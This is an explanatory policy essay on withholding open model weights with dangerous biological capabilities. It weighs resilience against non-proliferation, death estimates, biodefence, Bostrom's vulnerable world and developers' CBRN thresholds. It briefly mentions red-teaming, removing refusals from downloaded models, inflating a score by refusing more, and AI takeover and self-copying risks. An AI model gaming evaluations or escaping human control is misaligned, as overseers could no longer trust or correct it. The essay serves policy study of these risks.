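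More people can examine an open model, though they see less of it than the comparison with software implies. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of open-source AI, argues that people cannot properly study a system from its weights alone, without the training data and code. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) likewise calls for fully open-source models for science. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), writing in the Wisconsin Law Review, want the law to treat openness component by component, since a developer can publish some parts of a system and withhold others.

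Correcting a flaw is harder still, since nobody can make the owners of old copies switch to a better version. Software users also put off updates, but faulty software usually harms the person running it, so he has a reason to install the fix. Someone who wants a model's help with a pathogen will keep the old version because of the flaw, and he may learn from a public report which version to keep.

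Outside scrutiny should therefore work much better on some faults than on others. If outsiders find that a model writes insecure code or gives bad medical advice, its honest users will want the improved version. But if they find that it gives unusually good advice on growing a dangerous virus, publishing a safer version does nothing about the copies already in circulation.

Supporters of openness can reply that the discovery is still useful as a warning. Narayanan and Kapoor make this case in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They assume that people can misuse any model and want red-teaming, or testing by simulated attack, to show what new models make possible, so that others can prepare. Independent researchers can run these tests on open weights without a company's permission. But the warning would come after release, and Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models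 ever be safe* cautions that an open model's dangers may become clear only after a major misuse. A developer could get much of the same benefit by giving outside testers full access before deciding whether to release the weights.

According to Semafor, Nvidia proposes combining openness with strong safeguards, rules against misuse, rigorous evaluation and "rapid remediation". Developers can evaluate a model before release, but once someone else has a copy, they have no obvious way to fix it without that person's cooperation.

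### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper reason for doubting controls on models is that harm depends on context the model often lacks. Their usual example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks its reader into opening a malicious link. The email may be an ordinary note about a deadline, and the model that drafts it has no access to the website behind the link. A developer could only stop the model from helping by making it refuse to write emails.

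They apply this to biology too. They argue that most of what an attacker would need to ask concerns ordinary laboratory work, so to be sure that a model could not help, a developer would have to make it refuse all bioengineering requests. They would put the main defences where an attack takes place, as is already done for phishing with email filters and browser warnings. For biological weapons, they favour controls on dangerous materials and screening of DNA orders.

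*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a 2024 reply, objects that some protections belong in the model and that deciding where to put each one takes judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make exceptions, such as for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also grant that closed models have a notable advantage because a company can search an account's history for misuse. That history supplies some of the context a single request lacks, so their emphasis on context is partly a reason to keep dangerous abilities on monitored servers.

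Their view of the biology is also dated. In 2024 they wrote that information about pathogens was easy to find and that the hard parts were getting materials, culturing cells and spreading the pathogen. The later o3 result on virology troubleshooting is directly relevant to culturing cells, but not to whether an attacker can get the materials.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that resilience is a better policy than non-proliferation. By non-proliferation they mean any attempt to limit how many people have powerful AI, including bans on open weights. Governments could enforce it for nuclear weapons, at great expense, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make or hide. AI has no equivalent, since the main techniques are public and training keeps getting cheaper. They estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most. A government would have to keep adding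 restrictions to preserve that gap, and a single leak or a cheaper training method could still defeat them.

Resilience means a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor and Narayanan propose screening DNA orders, tracking access to dangerous materials and having trusted experts look for gaps in these defences by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. Such measures work whether an attacker learned from an open model, a stolen one or a university course, and they leave everyone else free to use the technology.

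This is a good argument for building defences, but a less complete one for releasing dangerous models before those defences are ready. A government can build defences and delay release at the same time, and a delay of a few months is worth having if someone uses it to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and they admit that American governments have been bad at the patient, cooperative work that resilience requires. But they fear that governments which rely on restrictions will neglect everything else.

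In the 2025 essay, they also place open release among the measures that should help if AI develops like earlier technologies but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course. Once a model's weights are released, however, a government can change course only on later models.

Their own history of computer security shows why it matters whether defences arrive before attacks. When worms first spread across the internet, they write, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Better browsers, automated testing and faster patching came later. Businesses lost billions of dollars in the meantime, but the internet recovered. If biological defences lagged behind attackers in the same way, a great many people could die.

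## The case for withholding the weights of dangerous models

Most people who want developers to keep some weights private have no quarrel with open models in general. They would let developers publish any model below a certain level of danger and have them hold back the weights of any model above it. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Some abilities could let a few people kill a very large number.
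2. If anyone can download a model with those abilities, some of the people who do so will mean harm.
3. Nobody can watch what they do with the weights or take the weights back.
4. Society cannot yet reliably prevent or contain the attack that might follow.
5. If the developer keeps the weights, most of those people will not get the same abilities elsewhere.
6. So the developer must find out before release whether a model has such abilities and, if it does, withhold the weights at least until defences improve.

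Hardly anyone disputes that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. People disagree about how close a model brings an attacker to mass killing, how well defences would work, and how much one developer achieves by withholding weights when others publish theirs.

### How far to go

A group of researchers led by the Centre for the Governance of AI made an early case for withholding weights in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023). They wrote that open release had so far done much more good than harm, and they did not claim that any existing model was too risky to release. But they expected that some models soon would be, and advised developers not to publish those, "at least initially". A model that is too dangerous to release one year might be safe a few years later if society has become better at withstanding misuse.

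Seger and colleagues also thought developers could provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as releasing a model in stages or giving auditors and researchers deeper access. One of their examples is a drug-discovery system that could also be used to find new toxins. If only a few authorised people could run it, everyone who needed the resulting medicines could still get them. This arrangement would suit patients better than scientists who wanted to use the system to investigate their own questions, and Seger and colleagues acknowledged that the alternatives have shortcomings.

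Dario Amodei set out his version of the case in a post that Anthropic published on July 27, 2026. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed banning open-weight models as a category. He thought that stopping American companies from using Chinese open models would do nothing against cyber or biological attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He worried more that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models, and he believed that danger didn't depend on whether anyone published the weights.

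Amodei instead wants mandatory testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, wherever its developer is based. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably does what its developers intend. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He would use the results to decide whether open weights add to the risk and whether developers can reduce it.

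Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* called this position ambiguous. Amodei praises open models that lack dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If models had to pass a test before release, even a rule that bans no category of model could eventually block every leading open model. That would depend on how regulators worded the threshold and whether developers could remove the dangerous ability and try again.

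The Centre for Future Generations prefers a graded system to a single cutoff. Conditions for release would tighten as models improved, and in the most sensitive fields only verified users with approved purposes might get the weights. Meta tried something similar in 2023, when it gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers case by case, but according to Seger and colleagues, the weights leaked a week later.

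### Counting the deaths

In May 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimated that publishing the weights of models with that level of capability would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if nobody published them and closed models had good safeguards. He was very uncertain about this figure.

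Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt reckons that Covid-19 killed around 30 million people and that open models at this level would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". The simplest version of the sum is:

30 million deaths × 0.001 a year = 30,000 deaths a year

To reach 100,000 from pandemics of that size alone, the added chance would have to be about 0.33% a year. Greenblatt's higher total also includes the possibility of much deadlier pandemics and of attacks that inspire imitators. The estimate depends heavily on how many people with even slight competence would attempt an attack, which nobody knows. Terrorists have seldom chosen the methods that would kill the most people, which would lower the estimate. But Greenblatt thinks one widely reported attack could lead to others, as has happened with mass shootings.

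He then values each life at $1 million to $10 million, partly to allow for the wider economic damage of a pandemic. This makes the yearly cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset that, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the model only through its developer's servers. He doubts the gain would be that large. If nothing else were at stake, he would judge the release harmful.

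But Greenblatt worries more about later AI systems that could escape human control. He gives a roughly 30% chance of an AI takeover and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. Open weights help outside researchers study this problem, and he thinks they also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He concludes these benefits probably outweigh the deaths that open models could cause.

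Greenblatt reaches this conclusion because the second risk is so large. Twenty per cent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion, so a year of open releases would offset its 100,000 deaths if it reduced that expected toll by one part in 16,000. If the expected toll from later AI were a thousand times smaller, the reduction would have to be about 6%, which is a lot to expect from some extra research and publicity. His conclusion therefore depends much more on his forecast about future AI than on anything in biology.

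He says two things would weaken this argument. He would not accept the deaths if he expected companies and governments to handle later risks well. Open models would also be less useful if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed ones. Developers could also publish small models and withhold large ones. This would preserve much of the benefit if researchers work mostly on small models, which are cheaper to run.

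Greenblatt's practical advice is less favourable to release than the calculation might suggest. He describes publishing such models as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and he does not campaign for it, though he also thinks people who mainly fear an AI takeover should not campaign against it. He wants companies that release them to test them properly, leave virology out of the training data and support stricter screening of DNA orders. He would also draw a line, but at a higher level of ability. He expects to oppose release once models can, for instance, speed up AI progress by about half, survive and copy themselves without human help, or greatly accelerate research into new biological weapons.

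### Attack and defence in biology

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen society's defences than limit access to models. Supporters of withholding doubt that biological defences can keep up. Amodei fears that capable models could help people turn viruses into weapons quickly and with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines. Researchers designed candidate vaccines within weeks of seeing the virus's genome, but trials took most of 2020 and vaccinating the world took far longer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that a pathogen multiplies while defenders are still working, and that many viruses have no cure. It recommends spreading dual-use technology widely where it favours defence and restricting it where it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe.

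Seger and colleagues use five questions from the researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe to decide which side a publication favours. The middle column below follows their answers for software, and the right-hand column applies the same questions to knowledge about dangerous pathogens.

| Question | Flaw in ordinary software | Knowledge about a dangerous pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because flaws are easy to find | States probably would; for individuals it is disputed |
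| Can each side use it? | Yes | Most people with the laboratory skill are not attackers |
| How many people will work on a remedy? | Potentially many programmers | A limited number of laboratories and companies |
| Is there a good remedy? | Usually a patch that fully fixes the flaw | Sometimes a vaccine or drug, after long development |
| Can defenders distribute it? | Yes, through automatic updates | Factories must make it and clinics must give it to people |

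Biology looks worse than software on the last three questions but better on the second, although a model that supplied missing laboratory skill would erode that advantage. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded only tentatively that publishing more capable AI models would tend to favour attackers, and Seger and colleagues expect the balance to differ between models.

Others reply that defenders do not have to wait for a vaccine. *The Four Pillars* proposes protective equipment, physical barriers and sterilisation, early-warning systems that can detect unknown pathogens, and rapid medical treatment. It favours general defences because a creative attacker could alter a pathogen in too many ways to prepare for each one. *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* also recommends better protective equipment, along with air filtration and far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that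 kills germs. In *Reinforcing biosecurity*, the Centre for Future Generations adds faster vaccine development and cites an international goal of having a vaccine within 100 days of detecting a new pandemic.

Slowing the spread matters even if governments meet that goal. Suppose doctors detect an outbreak at 100 cases and the number doubles every five days. After 100 days of unchecked growth there would be about 100 million cases. If filters and masks slowed the doubling to every ten days, there would be about 100,000. Real outbreaks do not grow so steadily, because people change their behaviour and eventually become immune, but halving the speed of spread would still prevent a great many infections while the factories got ready.

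The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes AI models that help plan wastewater sampling, so that health officials spot an outbreak sooner, and others that flag mutations likely to evade immunity. These systems can miss a pathogen where sampling is patchy or the reference databases are incomplete. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends using AI to strengthen defences in advance, so that causing severe harm takes considerable resources even with AI's help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that some of these tools could also help attackers.

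Attackers have the advantage partly because governments have spent so little on defence. Most buildings have neither far-UVC lamps nor good filters, and installing them would take years. Better protection would justify a looser limit on open release, and Seger and colleagues had this in mind when they wrote "at least initially".

Sceptics of the asymmetry also argue that attackers have a harder job than Amodei's comparison implies. The attack he fears is fast only if a model can speed up the making of a weapon, and a well-funded group has failed at that step before. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed, and it used a chemical nerve agent in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. However, the cult was highly motivated but lacked enough skill, so its failure is reassuring only if AI models cannot supply much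 of that skill.

Withholding weights can be combined with other safeguards. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra describes a strategy with four layers: controlling access to information, keeping materials from attackers, detecting misuse early, and responding quickly while tracing who was responsible. Withholding weights would belong to the first layer, and the others would still be needed if it failed.

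### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its most general form. He pictured invention as drawing balls from an urn, where white balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, and the rest grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

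His main example is nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. If physicists had discovered that anyone could build one from glass, metal and a battery, governments could not have kept the secret for long or removed the materials from circulation.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the worst crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least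 as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom imagines two weapons that a team of five semi-skilled people could build with a year's work. If the weapon were a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it were a biological agent that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. A weapon that is hard to make can therefore still endanger the world if a single success kills enough people. He also suggests that halving the number of people who want to cause such destruction might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%.

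Bostrom concludes that to be safe from every invention of this kind, governments would need to intercept almost anyone who began preparing an attack. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and officers send out the police when something looks suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide, and he does not say whether it would be worth it.

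Many people reject this line of thought because they would rather accept some risk than live under mass surveillance, but they may still have a reason to favour withholding weights. If everyone had a model that made mass killing easy, governments would have few ways to prevent it other than watching everyone. Restricting a few developers intrudes on far fewer people. Bostrom also suggests some targeted measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

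Such restrictions are harder to maintain indefinitely. Bostrom considers censorship a stopgap at best, because other people can rediscover what one group conceals. Training also gets cheaper: Seger and colleagues cite estimates that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020 and that an equivalent would have cost about $450,000 by September 2022. To keep an ability scarce forever, a government would have to inspect more and more computers, and would end up with much of the surveillance it had hoped to avoid. Delaying the ability's spread by a few years would require much less surveillance.

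The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In his Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend, whether with bombs, germs or hacking. He also feared that very unlikely disasters would distort policy, much as lawyers warn that "bad cases make bad law". Past data would not reveal a sudden breakthrough, so the lack of a trend cannot rule one out. But if an imagined breakthrough were enough to justify restrictions, almost any technology could be restricted. Hanson's objection is a good reason to demand evidence about a particular model before withholding it, which the tests Amodei proposes are meant to provide.

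### If others release anyway

The case for withholding weights assumes that attackers won't get an equally capable model elsewhere. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss after delaying it for extra safety tests, in which its staff deliberately trained the model for malicious tasks. Within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations, according to the Centre for Future Generations. If OpenAI had withheld the weights, attackers would have lost little. Astral Codex Ten reports a slogan used by opponents of restrictions, "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". On this view, careful developers lose users and influence, honest people lose a tool, and criminals download a rival's model. Bostrom agrees at least in part, writing that when a technology makes mass destruction easy, one actor's extra caution "would do basically nothing".

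Withholding can still delay the danger. Astral Codex Ten puts the best open model about six months behind the closed frontier and says the gap has held for several years. A British government study mentioned in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* found a lag of a few months in cybersecurity. If Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths a year were right, a six-month delay would save about 50,000 lives on average, as long as better defences ended the danger on the same date either way. If the defences also came six months later, the delay would only postpone the deaths.

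The number of developers matters as well, because a single release is enough to make a dangerous model public. Suppose each developer able to build such a model has an independent 10% chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one publishes is 27% with three developers and 65% with ten. The 10% figure is invented, but the example shows why a voluntary promise to withhold weights works better among a few leading companies than it does once many others catch up.

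This is one reason supporters of withholding care about computer chips. Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, mainly to prevent China from overtaking American AI. He says the policy would also hamper the training of powerful models beyond the reach of American law. Critics in The Decoder argue that export controls mainly help China's own chip industry grow. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

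Chip controls would not constrain a developer that already has enough computing power, so Amodei says testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because an AI-assisted biological attack would threaten China too. The Chinese government has its own reason to stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model that could enable such an attack, even if it distrusts what Americans say about open models.

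## When information or a tool becomes enough for mass killing

Anyone who wants developers to withhold only dangerous models has to say how dangerous a model must be to justify withholding it. Judges, editors and officials faced similar questions about magazine articles, research papers and computer code long before anyone published model weights.

### Bombs, bird flu and computer code

In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used public sources and interviews, not classified documents, and he wanted to show that official secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out.

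Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, blocked publication in March while the case continued. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide but thought it might help a medium-sized country build the bomb faster. He wrote that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." In September, before an appeals court had ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article in November.

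Warren's order failed because the secret was an idea, and a second amateur could work it out much as Morland had. Weights are harder to reproduce. Someone who knows exactly how a leading model works still needs a lot of data and computing power to train one, so a developer can probably keep weights scarce for longer than the government kept Morland's article out of print. Warren's standard for blocking publication was also fairly low, since it was enough that the article might save a country some time.

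The next big dispute was about biology. By 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had produced altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. That December a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The recommendation was not binding. In January 2012 flu researchers paused such experiments for about a year.

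The board's plan depended on giving the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, but nobody had a system for deciding who qualified. A World Health Organization meeting in February, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured publishing in full after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised papers and reversed its decision, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence. Both papers had been published in full by the end of June.

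The board was in effect proposing managed access, and the proposal failed largely because nobody had set up a system for it beforehand. Managed access is easier for AI developers than for journal editors, because a developer can let a scientist use a model without handing over its weights, while an editor has to hand over the details themselves. The split vote gives some reason to doubt that experts will agree on a line, since 18 advisers read the same paper and a third of them still wanted to withhold part of it.

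Congress took a different approach to bomb-making instructions. A 1999 law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), makes it a crime to teach people how to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or to distribute such information, while intending it to be used for a federal crime of violence or knowing that the particular recipient intends to use it that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years. In 2020 a court sentenced Jarrett Smith, a US soldier who had shared instructions for explosives online, to two and a half years.

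Guilt under this law depends on what the teacher intended or knew, so the same page of text can be legal in a library and criminal in a message to a would-be bomber. A developer that publishes weights for everyone normally has no such intent and knows nothing about any particular user. The law therefore doesn't cover ordinary open release, though it might apply to someone who adapted a model for a group he knew was planning an attack. It also applies only after someone has passed on the information.

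Two further disputes concerned code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program's source code, the version that programmers write and read. The government classed encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1999 two of the three judges on a federal appeal panel held that his source code was a form of expression, and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional because it gave officials too much discretion and the courts too little power to review their decisions. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did.

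The panel relied on the fact that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and it stressed that it was not declaring all software to be speech. Nobody writes model weights by hand or can read them the way cryptographers read source code, so a developer would have a weaker argument than Bernstein had. The developer could reply that researchers share weights as scientific results, but lawyers still disagree about whether this makes weights speech.

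In 2013 Defense Distributed, a company founded by Cody Wilson, posted files for making a plastic pistol on a 3D printer. The State Department told it to take them down, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. The company sued, and in 2016 a federal appeals court refused, by two votes to one, to let it repost the files while the case continued. The majority reasoned that wrongly keeping the files down would cause the company some delay, while wrongly allowing them up would leave them on the internet for good. The court did not decide whether the files were protected speech. In 2018 the State Department settled and agreed to let the company publish, but several states went to court to stop it. The Commerce Department later took over the rules and kept a licence requirement for posting such files.

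The 2016 reasoning largely applies to model weights too, because a developer can delay a release but cannot recall the weights afterward. Later events are less helpful to regulators, since copies of the pistol files stayed online throughout the litigation. Officials who want a licensing rule to work therefore need to have it in place before the first release.

### What a threshold has to specify

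AI developers have mostly built their capability thresholds into what Anthropic calls if-then commitments, which require a developer to add stricter safeguards if a model reaches the threshold. To define a usable threshold, developers have to answer roughly the same questions that Warren and the flu board faced.

Whether help is enough for mass killing depends first on who gets it. There are many more novices than trained virologists, but a novice needs help with nearly everything, while a virologist may need it with only one thing. States have their own specialists. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compared the published policies of twelve developers and found that they described possible attackers very unevenly. Microsoft's policy mentions attackers' education, from a science degree to a PhD, while those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia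 describe no attackers. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published nothing of the kind, although they have the most reason to think about attackers before a release.

A threshold must also specify what kind of agent the help is for. A known agent has a scientific literature and perhaps a vaccine, while a novel one might have neither but takes rarer skill to design. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) match the main companies' lower thresholds to a novice with a known agent and their upper thresholds to an expert team with an enhanced or novel agent. They place state programmes beyond both thresholds.

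The effect of a model's help also depends on which stages of an attack it makes easier. Anterola and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances at each stage, as Ng recommends. Each chance assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice has a 50% chance of planning an attack properly, 10% of getting the materials, 10% of making the agent, 20% of testing it and 20% of releasing it. His overall chance is 1 in 5,000. If a model makes the planning certain to succeed, his chance only doubles, to 1 in 2,500, because the other stages are still as hard. If the model also doubles his chances of making and testing the agent, his overall chance rises to 1 in 625, eight times the original.

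Some stages can be passed in more than one way, which weakens the bottleneck. A person with two independent options, each with a 10% chance of working, has a 19% chance of succeeding with at least one. Anterola and colleagues therefore warn that modeling the process as a simple chain of single steps understates the danger.

A model's help also counts only if the person could not have got it otherwise, so the assessment depends on the baseline. That could be a library, the internet before chatbots, or the AI models already in circulation. A model might look alarming compared with a library but add nothing to what existing models provide.

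Finally, a threshold needs to specify how much harm is too much, usually in deaths or dollars, and it should account for how people will get the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected harm by an exposure factor, set at 1 for a model that the public can use through its developer's servers. The factor is lower if only vetted users have access, and it can exceed 1 for open weights. The same model could therefore fall below the threshold as a hosted service and above it as a download.

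### How developers word their thresholds

The OpenAI rows below come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the Anthropic rows come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's September 2025 wording, and Zhang quotes Meta's April 2026 wording. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Level | Who gets the help | What else the developer specifies |
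|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can do the work itself | The expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model, connected to equipment, can make a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
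| Anthropic, non-novel weapons (CB-1) | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | The model can replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, in a comparison with the best AI models of 2023, and the harm could match or exceed that of Covid-19 |
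| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" in a set of reference scenarios |
| Meta | A range, from small cells with low or moderate skill to a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors | Tests should allow for attackers' money, computing power and access to restricted materials and laboratories |

According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), the lower thresholds in developers' policies largely share three requirements: the user is not an expert, the help lets that person reliably produce and deploy a weapon, and the improvement is material, meaning statistically significant and large enough to matter.

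The thresholds still differ in ways that could change whether a model meets them. OpenAI's High requires only help with creating a threat, while Anthropic's CB-1 also requires help with deploying it. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline, from before ChatGPT, so a model can reach High even if rival models already give the same help. Anthropic states no baseline for CB-1. Google DeepMind's level depends on expected harm, which includes how many people would try and what would happen next, whereas OpenAI's depends on what the model can do for one person.

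None of them specifies how often the help has to work. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complains that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. If 10,000 malicious novices used such a model, one would succeed on average under the first reading, and all 10,000 would under the second. Other policies have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for promising to act on "material uplift" without quantifying it.

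In its safety report on Claude Opus 4.7, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote of CB-1 that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold." It was applying the threshold anyway, as a precaution. At the time, the upper threshold covered any model that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams, and Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met that description if it was taken literally.

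In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) revised the upper threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", and the table above gives the new version. Anthropic had a good reason to change it, because many existing models had crossed the old threshold and it could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest. But the new test, replacing a scarce specialist, is a much higher standard than the old test of significant help, and Anthropic wrote both. Outsiders can reasonably ask whether a company should be able to change its own threshold after its models reach it.

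OpenAI's wording may soon change as well. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In late October it was still applying the April 2025 version (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, 2026). That month it rated GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations, High but not Critical for biological and chemical risk (Infobae, *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo*, 2026).

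OpenAI requires strong security for the weights of any model at High, and Anthropic's recommendations at CB-1 include precautions against weight theft. Publishing the weights would make both pointless. So although developers wrote these lower thresholds mainly for closed models, in practice a developer that follows them has to stop publishing weights once a model reaches one.

### How many deaths count as a catastrophe

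OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. State legislators set much lower thresholds. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same figures, according to Anterola and colleagues. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had set the threshold at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured.

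An attack that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under California and New York law but would fall well short of OpenAI's definition. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in its safety policy and addresses the legal definitions in separate documents. Anterola and colleagues point out that a threshold set for mass-casualty attacks will miss smaller attacks that the laws already cover. Developers' thresholds and the legal definitions can coexist if people treat the thresholds as additions to the law rather than interpretations of it.

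SB 53 also sets a baseline by excluding risks from information that people can already find in substantially similar form somewhere other than an AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook to show that information was already available, but not a rival's chatbot. This works reasonably well for a single fact, but it is less clear how it applies when a model collects facts from 200 papers, puts them in order and corrects the reader's mistakes, since the result was not public even though each fact was.

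### Why the line blurs

Models improve gradually, so any exact line will separate models that are almost the same. Anthropic once set a warning level at twice the score that people achieved without AI in a planning exercise, and one of its models reached 1.97 times that score. A model at 2.01 would have crossed the line despite being little different. An arbitrary line can still be useful, as speed limits and drinking ages are. But those limits are based on long records of crashes, and there are almost no sophisticated biological attacks on record to help decide where a line for AI models should go.

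A line based on test scores is exact but not always meaningful. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) proposed a warning line in biology that combined knowledge and reasoning scores with how often a model refused harmful requests. Most of the models tested in 2025 had already crossed it, so it is of limited use for choosing between them. Counting refusals is a particular problem for open-weight models, because a model could improve its combined score by refusing more, and anyone who downloaded it could then remove the refusals.

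Facts that are harmless separately may also be dangerous together. Morland's article was an early example, because the government worried much less about his published sources than about his account of how they fitted together. Under American classification rules, officials may classify a collection of individually unclassified items if together they reveal something the separate items do not. A censor can apply that rule to a finished document, but there is no such document to inspect for a model, which can combine what it learned in any way its user asks. A tester therefore has to judge what the model can put together as well as the individual facts it can provide.

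Tacit knowledge is the strongest reason to doubt that text alone could be enough. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laratories trying to build a new type of laser. He found that none succeeded using published papers alone, and that those that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built one. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied the Soviet and American biological weapons programmes, argued in a 2014 book that their results depended on teams who had worked together for years. If that is right, a novice with complete instructions could still be far from being able to build a weapon, and a threshold based on the information a model can provide would be too low.

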